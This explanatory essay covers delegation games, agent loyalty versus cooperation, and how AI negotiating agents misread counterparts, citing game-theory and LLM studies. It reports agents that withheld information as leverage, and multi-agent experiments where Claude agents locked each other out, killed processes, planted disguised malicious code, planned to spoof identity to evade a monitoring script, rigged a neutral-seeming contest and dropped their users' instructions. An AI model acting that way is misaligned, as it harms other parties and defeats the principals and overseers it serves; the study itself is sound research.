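*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) gives the most complete formal treatment of how loyalty and cooperation combine. In game theory, a game has players, a set of strategies for each player, and a utility function for each player that assigns higher numbers to the outcomes preferred. A delegation game combines an *agent game*, whose utilities express the agents' preferences, with a *principal game*, which has the same strategies but utilities that express the principals' preferences. Only the agents act, and each principal has exactly one agent.

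In the running example, two self-driving cars carry passengers, here called Ana and Ben. Each car can take the autobahn (route A), which is worth 6 to it, or the beachfront road (route B), which is worth 2. If both cars choose the same route, congestion reduces its value to each car by 3 on the autobahn or 2 on the beachfront. The passengers' preferences differ somewhat from their cars' because Ana likes the view.

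| Ana's car, Ben's car | Cars' utilities | Cars' average | Passengers' utilities | Passengers' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 3, 3 | 3 | 2, 3 | 2.5 |
| A, B | 6, 2 | 4 | 3, 3 | 3 |
| B, A | 2, 6 | 4 | 4, 6 | 5 |
| B, B | 0, 0 | 0 | 3, 0 | 1.5 |

Sourbut and colleagues measure welfare as the average of the players' utilities. *Maximal welfare* is the highest average any outcome gives, which is 4 for the cars. *Ideal welfare* is the average the players would get if they could all have their favourite outcomes at once. For the cars this is 6, which they can't reach because they can't both have the autobahn to themselves.

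If we ignore Ana's taste for the view for now and assume that both passengers' preferences exactly match their cars', the cars are perfectly loyal. Each car then does better on the autobahn whatever the other does. It gets 3 instead of 2 if the other car is there too, and 6 instead of 0 if it isn't. Both cars therefore take the autobahn and each passenger gets 3, although an average of 4 was possible. This is the game's only *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy.

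The outcome with the higher average is worse for the passenger who takes the beachfront, who gets 2 instead of 3. The cars need a way to share the gain. They could toss a coin before each trip to decide who gets the autobahn, and each passenger would average 4. Or the car that has the autobahn to itself could give 2 units to the other, if the passengers' utilities can be exchanged like money. Each passenger would then have 4, and neither would gain by switching roads, though the cars would still have to agree on who goes where.

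Measured by the passengers' real preferences, the jam on the autobahn gives Ana 2 and Ben 3. A car loyal to Ana would instead take the beachfront, which is never worse for her, and a car loyal to Ben would take the autobahn, which is never worse for him. Ana would then get 4 and Ben 6, the best result for each. So the same traffic jam can come from too little loyalty or from too little cooperation.

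### Four measures

Sourbut and colleagues define alignment by what the players want and capability by how well they play, so an agent can have one without the other. They measure both for individual agents and for groups, which gives four measures, all on a scale from 0 to 1.

*Individual alignment* (IA) compares an agent's utility function with its principal's. The raw numbers would mislead, because doubling all of an agent's utilities or adding ten to each leaves its preferences unchanged. The method therefore standardises both functions first. In the simulations, this means subtracting the mean and then dividing by the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squares. Each function becomes a vector of length 1. The measure is 1 minus half the distance between the two vectors. If *r* is the correlation between the two utility functions, that distance is √(2 − 2*r*), so

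IA = 1 − ½√(2 − 2*r*)

An agent with the same preferences as its principal has *r* = 1 and scores 1. One with exactly opposite preferences has *r* = −1 and scores 0. If the two functions are uncorrelated, *r* = 0 and the score is about 0.29. The scale is stricter than it looks, since even a correlation of 0.9 gives only 0.78. In the car example, the correlation is about −0.16 for Ana and her car and 0.98 for Ben and his, which gives 0.24 and 0.90. (The worked example in the appendix to the paper uses another way of measuring distance, for the sake of rounder numbers, and gets 1/3 and 5/6.)

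Used this way, the formula gives every outcome equal weight, including outcomes that nobody would ever choose. Sourbut and colleagues defend this by arguing that a game's outcome doesn't change how far two sets of preferences agree. But a tenant's agent could match her views on dozens of absurd leases, rank the two realistic ones in the wrong order and still score well.

*Individual capability* (IC) measures how well an agent responds to what the others are doing, judged by its own preferences. The best available response scores 1 and the worst scores 0. If Ben's car is on the autobahn, Ana's car can get a payoff of 3 or 2. If it chose by tossing a coin, it would get 2.5 on average, which is an IC of 0.5.

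*Collective alignment* (CA) measures how similar the agents' preferences are. It averages the distance between each agent's standardised utility and the welfare of the whole group, giving more weight to agents with stronger preferences. Agents that all have the same preferences score 1. Two agents with equally strong preferences score 0 if one always loses what the other gains. For any two agents with equally strong preferences, the formula is the same as the one for individual alignment, except that *r* is now the correlation between the two agents' utilities. The cars have a correlation of about 0.15 and score 0.35.

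*Collective capability* (CC) measures how much of the gap between the worst equilibrium and maximal welfare the agents close. If the two cars average 3, as in the jam, they score 0. An average of 3.5 scores 0.5, and 4 scores 1. When the agents make individual mistakes, a score of 0 instead corresponds to the worst result that mistakes of that size allow.

Sourbut and colleagues prove that the four measures are independent. If any three are held fixed, there is still a game for each possible value of the fourth. Evidence that an agent is loyal is therefore, by itself, no evidence about whether it can cooperate.

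Collective alignment corresponds to similar aims, and collective capability to the ability to reach joint gains. Correct beliefs and shared norms have no measure of their own. A norm, a promise or a conversation counts only if it raises the welfare the agents reach, in which case it adds to their collective capability. This keeps the theory general, but it also means that collective capability describes the result and doesn't explain it. If the cars average 3.5, they score 0.5 by definition, and a designer who wants to raise the score doesn't learn what produced it.

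### Loyal, competent agents can still fail

According to Lemma 2 of the paper, there are games with only one equilibrium in which agents lose almost everything their principals could have had, although each agent is perfectly capable and perfectly aligned with its own principal. The proof uses a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player can cooperate or defect. Suppose that two cooperators get 0.99 each and two defectors get 0.01 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player gets 0.01 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so two loyal agents both defect and each principal gets 0.01 instead of 0.99. The loss is 98% of the range from worst to best, and other numbers can bring it as close to 100% as one likes.

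Two negotiating agents could face the same choice when deciding whether to reveal which term matters most to their principals. Both principals gain if both agents are open. But an agent may do even better for its principal by listening and revealing nothing, so a loyal agent has a reason to withhold this information.

Lemma 4 shows that agents with almost identical preferences can fail just as badly, so conflict between the principals doesn't fully explain the failure. The proof uses the Traveller's Dilemma, in which two travellers each claim a sum of money between, say, $2 and $100. If the claims are equal, both receive that sum. If they differ, the lower claimant receives the lower claim plus $2, and the higher claimant receives the lower claim minus $2. Claiming $100 each would be nearly ideal for both. But if one traveller claims $100, the other gets $101 by claiming $99. The same reasoning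 then leads to $98, and so on down to $2, which is the only equilibrium.

The two travellers' payoffs range from $0 to $101 but never differ by more than $4, so the travellers largely agree on which outcomes are good. Yet perfect reasoning costs each of them 97% of that range. As the number of possible claims grows, collective alignment approaches 1 and the loss approaches the entire range.

Slightly imperfect agents might do much better here. If the other traveller claims $100, replying with $100 earns only $1 less than the best reply, so two agents that each have an individual capability of 0.99 could both claim $100. But in Lemma 5, Sourbut and colleagues construct a game in which perfectly rational agents reach ideal welfare, while agents that fall short of perfect rationality by any given margin, however small, can end up close to the worst outcome.

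### When loyal agents cooperate perfectly

According to Proposition 3, agents with perfect scores for individual alignment, individual capability and collective capability always reach an outcome that is Pareto-optimal for their principals, meaning that no principal could do better without another doing worse. They may still miss the outcome with the highest welfare for the principals, because standardising an agent's utilities removes their scale, which determines how much that agent counts when the agents trade off outcomes.

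Suppose a tenant and a landlord can agree on either of two leases. The late, short lease is worth 9 to the tenant and 4 to the landlord, for a total of 13. The early, long lease is worth 5 to the tenant and 6 to the landlord, for a total of 11. The tenant's agent uses her numbers. The landlord's agent ranks the leases as he does, but on a scale three times as large, so it scores them 12 and 18. Both agents have perfect individual alignment. When they cooperate to maximise the sum of their own utilities, the late, short lease scores 9 + 12 = 21 and the early, long lease scores 5 + 18 = 23. They choose the early, long lease, which is worth 2 less in total to the principals.

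This can't happen if every agent's scale is the same multiple of its principal's, in which case the agents are well *calibrated*. It also can't happen if all the agents have identical preferences, but then they have nothing to trade off.

Sourbut and colleagues argue that agents which settle trade-offs between their principals must give each side some weight, even if it may seem odd to call this the software's "welfare". The weights may come from the principals' instructions or from rates of exchange between goods, fair or not. A landlord who tells his agent never to give way could therefore gain extra weight. The result also assumes that the tenant's utility can be added to the landlord's. Someone who rejects such comparisons can keep only the part about Pareto-optimal outcomes.

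### A limit on what the principals can lose

Theorem 1 combines these sources of loss. Write Ŵ for the principals' welfare and W for the agents'. The theorem says:

Ŵₘₐₓ − Ŵ ≤ (4K/n) Σ m̂ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r\*(W₀ − Wₑ) + r\*(1 − CC)(Wₘₐₓ − W₀) + R

On the left is the principals' *welfare regret*, the difference between the best average they could have had and the one they got. The right-hand side has four terms:

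- (4K/n) Σ m̂ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) is the loss from disloyal agents. The formula multiplies each agent's misalignment by m̂ᵢ, the strength of its principal's preferences, so a disloyal agent costs more when its principal has more at stake. The number of principals is n, and K is a constant that depends on how one measures distance. It is 1 for the Euclidean length.
- r\*(W₀ − Wₑ) is the loss from individual mistakes. W₀ is the agents' welfare in the worst equilibrium, and Wₑ is the worst they can reach when each falls short of its best reply by the amount that its individual capability allows.
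- r\*(1 − CC)(Wₘₐₓ − W₀) is the loss from failed cooperation, the part of the gap between the worst equilibrium and the best outcome that the agents don't close.
- R is the loss from poor calibration. It disappears if the agents are well calibrated or have identical preferences.

The factor r\* converts the agents' units of utility into the principals'.

If the cars' objectives match their passengers', the first, second and fourth terms are zero. The cars have a collective capability of 0, so the third term is (1 − 0)(4 − 3) = 1. By the theorem, the passengers lose at most 1, and they lose exactly 1. With a collective capability of 0.5, they would lose at most 0.5.

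The bound can also be too loose to be useful. For Ana and Ben with their real preferences, the disloyalty term alone is about 3.0. But their average loss in the worst possible outcome is only 3.5, so the theorem rules out very little. In a second calculation from the paper, the two cars' utilities add up to exactly 7 out of a possible 8, and the passengers' total is known only to lie between 5.5 and 9.1 out of a possible 10.

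Collective alignment appears in Theorem 1 only through R. In Proposition 7, it separately limits the gap between ideal and maximal welfare. When the players want very different things, even perfect cooperation leaves somebody without their favourite outcome. For the cars, the gap is 2 and the limit is about 2.8.

### Simulations

Sourbut and colleagues also checked the theory on random games. They varied one measure in steps while holding the other three at 0.9, and at each step they generated 25 games with about ten outcomes each. The principals' average welfare rose with each of the four measures. They concluded that alignment mattered more than capability in these games, which they attributed to the ease of coordinating when there are few outcomes. Collective alignment limited the principals' welfare even when everything else was nearly ideal.

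In further runs, the games had up to about 1,000 outcomes and the fixed measures took values from 0 to 1. The general pattern held, but the bounds became looser in larger games and at lower values. Another set of 100,000 simulated games confirmed that even loyal, fully cooperative agents can reduce their principals' welfare if they are badly calibrated.

The simulations are better support for the mathematics than for any claim about real negotiations. The utilities are random numbers, and the search covered only strategies without randomisation, because no available method finds all the randomised ones in all but small games. The players don't exchange messages or discover what the other side wants. The tenant also can't step in halfway through, as she could in practice, and her agent can't have a second principal, such as a letting platform.

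To use these measures on real agents, one would have to estimate them from observed behaviour. In tests on 100 random games of each size, alignment was much easier to estimate than capability. Estimating alignment requires only a sample of outcomes and the utilities that agents and principals attach to them, while estimating capability requires knowing what the agents could have achieved but didn't, and watching them act both alone and together.

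### Language models in similar games

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested whether language models cooperate when they have almost no reason not to. Ten copies of the same model played 20 rounds. Each copy held some of 100 pieces of information and always had two tasks open, each of which needed four pieces. The copies could request and send pieces for free, and a sender kept the piece it sent. Every copy was told to maximise the revenue of the whole system. A simple program completed 204 tasks by requesting everything it needed, sending whatever others requested and submitting finished tasks immediately. Gemini-2.5-Pro reached 79% of that, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 65%, o3-mini 50% and o3 only 17%. Among the eight models tested, performance had no clear link with general ability.

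To find the cause, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. When the system automatically answered every request, o3 reached 95%, so it could request pieces and submit tasks. When the system made the requests and only the decision to send was left to o3, o3 reached 15%. In 39% of its private notes, o3 wrote about withholding information or using it as leverage. A bonus worth a tenth of a task for every piece sent nearly tripled its output.

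This is good evidence that o3 withheld information on purpose. The evidence on o3-mini is weaker. o3-mini answered 95% of requests in normal play, but its output fell from 50% to 17% when the system made the requests. A model willing to help should have done better with more requests, so the automation may have changed something else, such as how many messages each copy had to handle.

It is also unclear which of the four measures was low. The ten copies of o3 had one instruction and so effectively one principal. They may have lacked collective capability, if they understood the shared goal but couldn't act on it together, or individual alignment, if they never adopted the goal. The delegation games framework can distinguish these cases only when someone knows the agents' utilities, which nobody can read directly from a language model.

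*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models on games in which the players' interests conflict, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and a Traveller's Dilemma with claims from $2 to $5. In single-round play, all six models defected every time. The reasons they gave were mostly their own payoff and what a rational opponent would do. Defecting is loyal and competent play for an agent whose principal wants the highest payoff, and it leads to the losses that Lemmas 2 and 4 describe.

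The models cooperated again when Tewolde and colleagues changed the rules to let them play repeatedly, see each other's records, hand their decision to a third party, or agree on payments that depended on what each player did. Payments and third parties worked best, while cooperation through repeated play fell sharply when the other players varied. They also combine known results to prove that, under each of these arrangements, self-interested players can sustain any outcome that all of them prefer to the original equilibrium. In the terms of delegation games, the arrangements raise the players' collective capability without changing their aims or individual capability.

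In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), each agent acts for a principal and submits a program to play the game. Each side can read the other's program, so a program can cooperate on condition that the other will too. The models wrote programs that analysed the opponent's code and adapted to it.

In all these games the payoffs are part of the rules, so each player knows what the other stands to gain. The tenant's agent does not know the landlord's payoffs. It has to work out from the messages of the landlord's agent that the landlord needs the late date for his repairs and would accept a short lease in return.

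## When agents misread what the other side values

The landlord's agent writes that the flat "will be ready at the end of the month", and the tenant's agent has to decide what this reveals about the landlord. He may have repairs to finish, he may want something in return for an earlier date, or his agent may simply name a date in every first message. An agent that guesses wrong has misread the other side, however loyal and willing to cooperate it is. Its false belief can be about:

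- *priorities*, meaning which terms matter most to the other principal;
- the other principal's *reservation value*;
- *the fairness standard*, the rule by which the other side judges whether a division of the gains is acceptable;
- *intent*, such as whether the other side is causing trouble on purpose;
- *source*, meaning whether a demand comes from the other principal or is only a habit of that principal's agent.

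### Priorities

Suppose the tenant, unlike in the last section, cares mostly about the move-in date, because she has to leave her current flat. Getting her way on the date is worth 8 to her, and getting her way on the length of the lease is worth 2. For the landlord, the date is worth 2 and the length 8. If they meet halfway on a term, each gets half of what that term is worth to them.

| Lease | Tenant | Landlord | Total |
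|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant's date, landlord's length | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Halfway on both | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Landlord's date, tenant's length | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Suppose each agent assumes that the other principal has the same priorities as its own principal. The tenant's agent then thinks that the landlord would lose 8 points from an early date, just as the tenant would lose 8 from a late one. It concludes that every possible lease gives the two sides a total of 10 points, so a trade would gain nothing and meeting halfway on both terms looks fair. Neither agent notices that each principal ends up with 5 points instead of 8.

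The worst lease in the table requires a further mistake, because a loyal agent would not knowingly give up 8 to gain 2. Both agents may have their own principals' priorities backwards, or both may be too obliging. In the second case, the tenant's agent gives up the date because it believes the landlord wants that most, and the landlord's agent gives up the length because it believes the tenant wants that most.

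The agents don't need exact numbers to avoid this. If the tenant's agent believed that the landlord valued each term at 5, it would be very wrong, but it would still see that trading the length for the date is better than meeting halfway.

People often make the first of these mistakes. Thompson and Hastie (1990), in *Social perception in negotiation*, found that most negotiators began by expecting the other side's interests to be completely opposed to their own. Researchers call this the fixed-pie assumption, because it treats the negotiation as a pie of fixed size in which a bigger slice for one side means a smaller slice for the other. It also showed in what negotiators said while thinking aloud, as Thompson and Hastie report in *Judgment tasks and biases in negotiation*. Many of them corrected it as they talked, mostly within the first few minutes, and those who learned early earned more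 than those who learned late. (Better negotiators may simply learn faster, so the early learning may not explain all of the extra earnings.)

A related mistake is to see a conflict where both sides want the same thing. Bazerman (2003), in *The Mythical Fixed Pie*, gives the example of a company that wants to train its staff to do more kinds of work, while the staff want the training because it makes their jobs safer. The staff ask for less training than both sides want because they expect management to resist. He also describes a negotiation simulated by Thompson, in which the parties had identical preferences on two of the eight issues. In 39% of pairs, the negotiators failed to settle on the outcome they both preferred for at least one of those two issues. According to Thompson and Hastie, this error and the fixed-pie assumption are separate and seem unrelated.

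Language models do worse on this point. *Mind or Message?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 160 negotiations between agents over job offers and supply contracts. Each negotiation covered five issues, and on one of them both sides wanted the same outcome. Each agent saw only how many points the outcomes were worth to its own principal. The agents reached a deal in 96.2% of the negotiations, but in 76.6% of those deals they failed to choose the outcome both sides wanted on the shared issue. On average, the deals lost 20.5% of the joint value available. A random choice among the packages both sides would accept loses 24.1%, so the agents did slightly better than chance overall. On the shared issue, where they only had to notice that they agreed, they missed the best outcome about as often as a random choice would.

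Li and colleagues then asked each agent what the other side wanted most. The agents were right 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. A model that had only read the negotiation transcript did about as well.

In the most informative test, outside readers with payoffs of their own read identical transcripts. When a reader's payoffs matched those of the party it was reading about, it named that party's top priority correctly 66.6% of the time. When its payoffs were the opposite, it was right 51.6% of the time. Because the transcripts were the same, the 15-point gap must come from the readers' own payoffs influencing their judgment. The tenant and the landlord each lose 3 points by making this mistake, although the readers made it only some of the time.

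*From Chats to Markets* (2026), a benchmark of buying and selling, counted deals as efficient if they fell within a small margin of tolerance. It found efficient deals more often, but still in only 21.2% of cases for Claude and 14.5% for GPT-5.4.

### Reservation values

A misreading can also prevent a deal. Suppose a buyer would pay up to 100 for a bicycle and the seller would accept as little as 80. Any price in between is good for both, and a sale would give them 20 to share. But the seller's agent believes the buyer would go up to 120, so it holds out for 110. The buyer's agent refuses, the seller's agent takes the refusal for a bluff, and the talks end without a sale. Both the buyer and the seller lose their share of the 20.

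An error in the other direction usually does less damage. If the seller's agent believed the buyer's limit was 90, it would sell at about 90. The seller would earn less than he could have, but the buyer would keep the difference. The sale would fail only if the agent put the limit below 80, because then it would see no point in bargaining.

Holding out can still be reasonable when the agent is unsure. Suppose it thinks the buyer's limit is either 120 or 100, and it can make only one final offer. A price of 100 earns the seller 20 either way, while 110 earns him 30 if the limit is 120 and nothing if it is 100. The higher price earns more on average only if the probability that the limit is 120 is greater than two-thirds. So the agent needs to estimate the buyer's limit and also know how reliable that estimate is.

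Language models seem bad at judging what the other side values. In the test by Li and colleagues, agents misjudged the other side's reservation value by 22.9 points on a 100-point scale. Every reservation value in that test was 30% of the best result available to that side, so an agent that assumed the other side's reservation value was like its own would probably have come closer. The agents were also almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. When asked about the other side's priorities, they gave an average confidence of 0.537 when they had the top priority right and 0.520 when they had it wrong.

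### Fairness standards

Two agents can know each other's values exactly and still disagree about which deal is fair. Suppose two firms want to share a warehouse and have to choose a site. The northern site is worth 4 to the first firm and 1 to the second, while the southern site is worth 2 to each. If they can't agree, both get nothing.

The first firm's agent might favour the northern site because the total is higher, 5 instead of 4. The second firm's agent might favour the southern site because the firm that does worse gets 2 instead of 1. A third rule, proposed by the mathematician John Nash, is to maximise the product of the two sides' gains. Under this rule, the firms would toss a coin between the sites, which gives them 3 and 1.5 on average. All three rules are impartial, in the sense that swapping the firms' places wouldn't change the answer. But if each agent insists on its own rule,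 the firms get no warehouse.

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues call this normative disagreement in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021), and the numbers come from one of their games. They trained pairs of simple learning agents separately and then let them play each other, as if two companies had built negotiators without consulting each other. In games with only one obvious way to cooperate, such as a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the separately trained agents usually cooperated. In games like the choice of warehouse, separately trained agents that followed the same fairness rule did slightly worse than agents trained together, and those that followed different rules did much worse.

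In one of these games, agents also misread what the disagreement was about. They punished any partner that stopped cooperating, and sometimes punished partners that were only following a different impartial rule. In the example of the two firms, the second firm's agent proposes the southern site in good faith, the first firm's agent mistakes this for greed, and the cooperation both firms wanted breaks down.

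Stastny and colleagues then gave some agents a set of acceptable rules instead of just one. Such an agent checks whether its partner's behaviour fits another rule in the set. If it does, the agent picks again from the set, and it punishes only behaviour that fits none of the rules. Cooperation improved considerably, and in the warehouse-like game it failed only when the two agents had no rule in common. But a flexible agent is easy to exploit. If it accepts either rule and its partner accepts only the one that favours the partner, they end up with the partner's rule every time.

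These agents were small programs trained for a particular game, so the experiments provide little evidence about how often language models fail in this way. They do show that full information isn't enough to prevent this failure, since each agent knew the other's payoffs.

### Intent

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents mistook each other for saboteurs. Three copies of one Claude model were told to convert the same Python program, each into a different language. They worked from separate machines on a shared copy of the program, and at first none knew the others existed. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times for each of several models and watched each run for up to four hours.

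Nobody in the experiment wanted to obstruct anyone, but each agent found that something kept interfering with its work, and agents on every model soon concluded that the others were doing it on purpose. They locked each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly found and killed each other's processes, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's. One agent planned to make its program report itself as the TypeScript version so that a rival's monitoring script would leave it alone.

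Anthropic sorted the runs into four outcomes: force, if one agent locked the others out; passivity, if all but one gave up; truce, if all three agreed on a way to stop; and no settlement. The newest model tested, Mythos 5, reached a truce in 98% of its runs, whereas most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended in force or never settled. In many of the peaceful runs, the agents left each other notes explaining their instructions, apologising and asking for a human to step in. An agent running on Opus 4.8 wrote that "my peers have behaved with integrity" and "I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon."

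The agents' instructions did conflict, since the program could move to only one language. Understanding each other could not have removed that conflict, but it could have changed how they responded. Locking the other agent out looks sensible to an agent that believes it has met a saboteur, but if it believes it has met a colleague with different orders, it makes more sense to ask whoever gave the orders.

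The false belief can also become true when agents act on it. The first agent to overwrite another's work did so innocently, but the second retaliated with real sabotage, which gave the first good grounds for its suspicion. *Misperceiving negotiation counterparts* similarly reports that human negotiators mostly attribute the other side's behaviour to personality, even though bargaining position largely determines it, and that acting on this belief can bring out the behaviour they expected.

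Suspicion makes agreement harder to reach because people discount what an opponent offers. Bazerman describes a 1990 study in which Americans judged an arms reduction plan. Of those who thought it came from Gorbachev, 56% said it strongly favoured the Soviet Union. Of those who thought it came from Reagan, 27% said it favoured the Soviet Union. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric interpretations of fairness*, point out that negotiators who make no concessions reach no agreement, but the other side discounts any concessions they do make.

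It isn't clear whether language models do the same. Agents read the other party's priorities just as accurately whether Li and colleagues described it as senior or junior. But neither label marked that party as an enemy, which is what mattered in the arms study.

The principals may also not have wanted a truce. In several runs, agents on Mythos 5 settled the matter with a contest for which language produced the fastest program. The agent using Rust looked for a measure that would seem neutral but favour Rust. After it won, the others dropped their own users' instructions. Anthropic tested only its own models, with three copies of the same one in each run. Agents from different companies might find it harder to guess what the others are doing.

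### Source

An agent that reads another agent's messages correctly can still misjudge what the other principal wants. Suppose the landlord's agent asks for a deposit of two months' rent because it does so in every negotiation, though the landlord would be happy with one month's. The tenant's agent assumes the landlord wants the larger deposit and offers a later move-in date in exchange for a smaller one. The move-in date matters most to the tenant and hardly at all to the landlord, who would have accepted the smaller deposit without the concession.

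How an agent bargains may reveal little about what its principal wants. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave agents randomly drawn priorities and had them negotiate the sale of a car with ten terms, from price and colour to warranty. The final price was only weakly related to how much either principal cared about price, but strongly related to the first price proposed. Agents playing the seller also tended to move towards what they thought the buyer wanted, whereas agents playing the buyer held back. An observer who tried to infer the principals' wishes from these moves could therefore mistake the effects of the agents' roles and the first price for the principals' preferences. Most of these results come from one model, Qwen3-235B, though Cosentino and colleagues repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1.

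An accommodating tone can make a party's priorities harder to identify. Li and colleagues rewrote one party's messages in an assertive or an accommodating tone without changing its offers. The other agent correctly named that party's top priority 52.5% of the time with the assertive wording and 47.2% with the accommodating wording. The effect is small, but it came from tone alone, which carried no information about what the principal wanted.

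This misreading has no close equivalent when people deal with each other directly. The more gaps an agent's instructions leave it to fill, the more likely the misreading becomes.

### How errors add up

Each step between one principal and the other side's agent can introduce an error. Take a question with two possible answers, such as whether the tenant cares more about the date or the length. Suppose that her agent has the answer right 61% of the time, the rate at which agents matched people's preferences in Project Swap, and that the landlord's agent reads her agent correctly 90% of the time. There are two ways for the landlord's agent to end up with the right answer:

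- both steps go right, with a probability of 0.61 × 0.90 = 0.549;
- both steps go wrong and the second error reverses the first, with a probability of 0.39 × 0.10 = 0.039.

Together that makes 0.588, or about 59%. Tossing a coin would give 50%.

For any number of steps with independent errors, the probability of ending with the right answer is

P = ½ + ½(2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1) … (2pₙ − 1)

where each p is the probability that one step goes right. Each step shrinks whatever advantage over a coin toss the earlier ones left. If the landlord's agent then passes the answer on to the landlord in a summary that is right 90% of the time, the figure falls from 59% to 57%.

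The formula also shows that reading the other side better helps little while the agents know so little about their own principals. If the landlord's agent never misread a message, the result would rise only from 59% to 61%. It would rise to 82% if the tenant's agent instead knew its own principal's preference 90% of the time.

A trade requires each agent to understand correctly what the other side prefers. If the tenant's agent is as likely to get the landlord's preference right as the landlord's agent is to get the tenant's, both are right only about 35% of the time.

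The 90% is also generous. In the test by Li and colleagues, where the top priority was one of five, agents identified it only 51% of the time. With five possible answers, a second error rarely corrects the first. If wrong guesses are spread evenly over the other four answers, combining the 51% with the 61% gives a correct result about 36% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The two figures come from very different tests, so the 36% is only a rough illustration.

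All of this assumes that the two agents' errors are independent, which is doubtful when both run on the same model. Suppose agents on that model tend to assume that tenants care most about the date, but this tenant cares more about the length. If her agent makes the usual assumption, the landlord's agent has no reason to doubt it, so a second error is unlikely to cancel the first. If her agent correctly reports that she cares more about the length, the landlord's agent is more likely to misread that message than one that fits the assumption. In the extreme case, where the landlord's agent misreads only correct messages, its chance of reaching the right answer falls from 59% to 51% (0.61 − 0.10). A shared assumption can also help, because it is right about most tenants. If the landlord's agent misread only wrong messages, it would reach the right answer 71% of the time.

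Anthropic found that copies of a model often make the same choices. When 30 agents started building a game at the same time, 18 independently named their code branch "mvp-game-loop". Agents that represent different people will have different briefs, and Anthropic expects them to vary more than its test agents did. But where the briefs don't cover something, one false assumption in a popular model could spoil many leases in the same way, so the errors would not average out.

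Agreement between the agents is therefore weak evidence that they have understood the principals. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, agents correctly identified what their partner believed about them 72.5% of the time, but the partner's belief was right only 51.2% of the time. Two agents can share a clear and consistent view of what the tenant wants even if the tenant would disagree with it.

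### Would more capable agents simply ask?

One could object that these mistakes come from weak models, and that a better agent would notice it didn't know what the landlord cared about and ask.

Anthropic gave groups of four agents decisions such as which candidate to hire. The facts that all four agents knew pointed to the wrong choice, while each fact that pointed to the right one was known to only one agent. An agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of cases, and groups on the other models in only 17% to 36%. This suggests that the strongest model was much better at bringing out useful information, at least when the agents shared a goal. Training may help smaller models too. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), a small model learns from demonstrations in which GPT-5.2 spells out what the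 other side wants and how it will respond before making a move.

Asking the other side questions is most useful for learning its priorities. Bazerman recommends that human negotiators do this, and that they also make several different offers at once that are equally good for their own side. Even if the other party rejects every offer, the ones it dislikes most show what it cares about. Thompson and Hastie's results suggest doing this early.

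An agent can trade well without knowing the other side's exact values. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested copies of the same model trading two resources after learning nothing about the other side's values, only which resource it preferred, or its exact values. When agents knew only the preferred resource, which an honest answer to "which matters more to you?" would reveal, GPT-6 Sol obtained 97.7% of the possible joint gains, compared with 90.8% when they knew the exact values. With exact values, agents on this model more often made counteroffers that increased their own gain but reduced the total. Exact values helped some other models, such as Claude Sonnet 5, which rose from 72.1% to 85.6%.

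But an agent can receive the answer and fail to use it to its principal's advantage. In some of the car negotiations, Cosentino and colleagues gave one or both agents a ranked list of the other side's priorities, as if they had asked and received a truthful reply. The agents understood the lists, and halfway through the negotiation, more than 70% of what informed buyers' agents wrote about the seller's priorities was correct. When both agents had lists, the deals were closer to efficient. When only the seller's agent had one, it used the list to please the buyer. On a scale from 0 for the reservation value to 1 for the ideal deal, the buyer gained 0.07 and the seller lost 0.04. The tenant's agent in the earlier example made a similar mistake when it gave up the date for too little in return.

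The share of negotiations that ended without a deal also rose from 13% to 22% when only the seller's agent had the list. This may be partly chance, because the rate for agents without any lists was 13% in one experiment and 5% in another with the same set-up. Making the agents state before each offer what they would give and what they wanted in return did not improve the deals. The models in these experiments are older than GPT-6 Sol, which used the other side's ranking well, so this weakness may be temporary.

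Reservation values are different because the other side has good reason not to reveal them. If the buyer's agent admits that its limit is 100, the seller's agent can ask for 99. Erdogan and colleagues also tested bargaining over a single price. In one condition, the agents knew only that some price would suit both sides. In another, they knew the seller's exact cost and the buyer's exact value. Each negotiation was scored from 0 for no deal to 1 for an even split. For the bicycle, a price of 90 would score 1 and a price of 99 would score 0.19. With six messages, exact figures raised GPT-6 Sol's average from 0.71 to 0.83 but lowered Grok 4.7's from 0.71 to 0.17. In an auction with three buyers and three sellers, exact figures led agents to demand so much that Claude Opus 5.5's share of the possible gains fell from 94.6% to 64.1%. An honest answer can therefore correct the misreading and still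 leave the principals without a deal. It would be safer for the agents to learn only that some price would suit both sides, but neither can confirm this without knowing both limits.

If the agents have different fairness standards, they can learn by asking that they disagree, but not which standard to use. The two firms can explain their reasons for preferring the northern and the southern site and still not agree on where to build the warehouse. They need a rule that both accept for choosing between the standards, such as a coin toss.

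Agents can end a conflict quickly by asking about each other's intent if they believe the answers, as the truces between Anthropic's agents show. Thinking to ask before acting is harder. Some agents on Mythos models locked the others out first and negotiated afterwards. A more capable agent can recognise the misunderstanding sooner, but it can also do more damage before it does.

Asking the other agent where a demand comes from may not be enough, since an agent may not know which of its demands come from its own habits. If the tenant's agent asks whether the landlord really needs two months' deposit, the landlord's agent may say yes because landlords usually do. A good agent would ask the landlord, since only he can settle it, but each question takes up some of the time he hoped to save by using an agent.

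## Whether one agent can believe what another says

The landlord's agent writes that the flat cannot be ready before the end of the month. If this is true, the tenant's agent should stop pressing for an earlier date and ask for a shorter lease in return. If it is only an opening position, pressing may work. The tenant's agent can understand the message correctly and still not know whether it is true, because it usually has nothing to check it against.

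### Withholding, bluffing, lying and manipulating

A representative can use the other side's ignorance in several ways:

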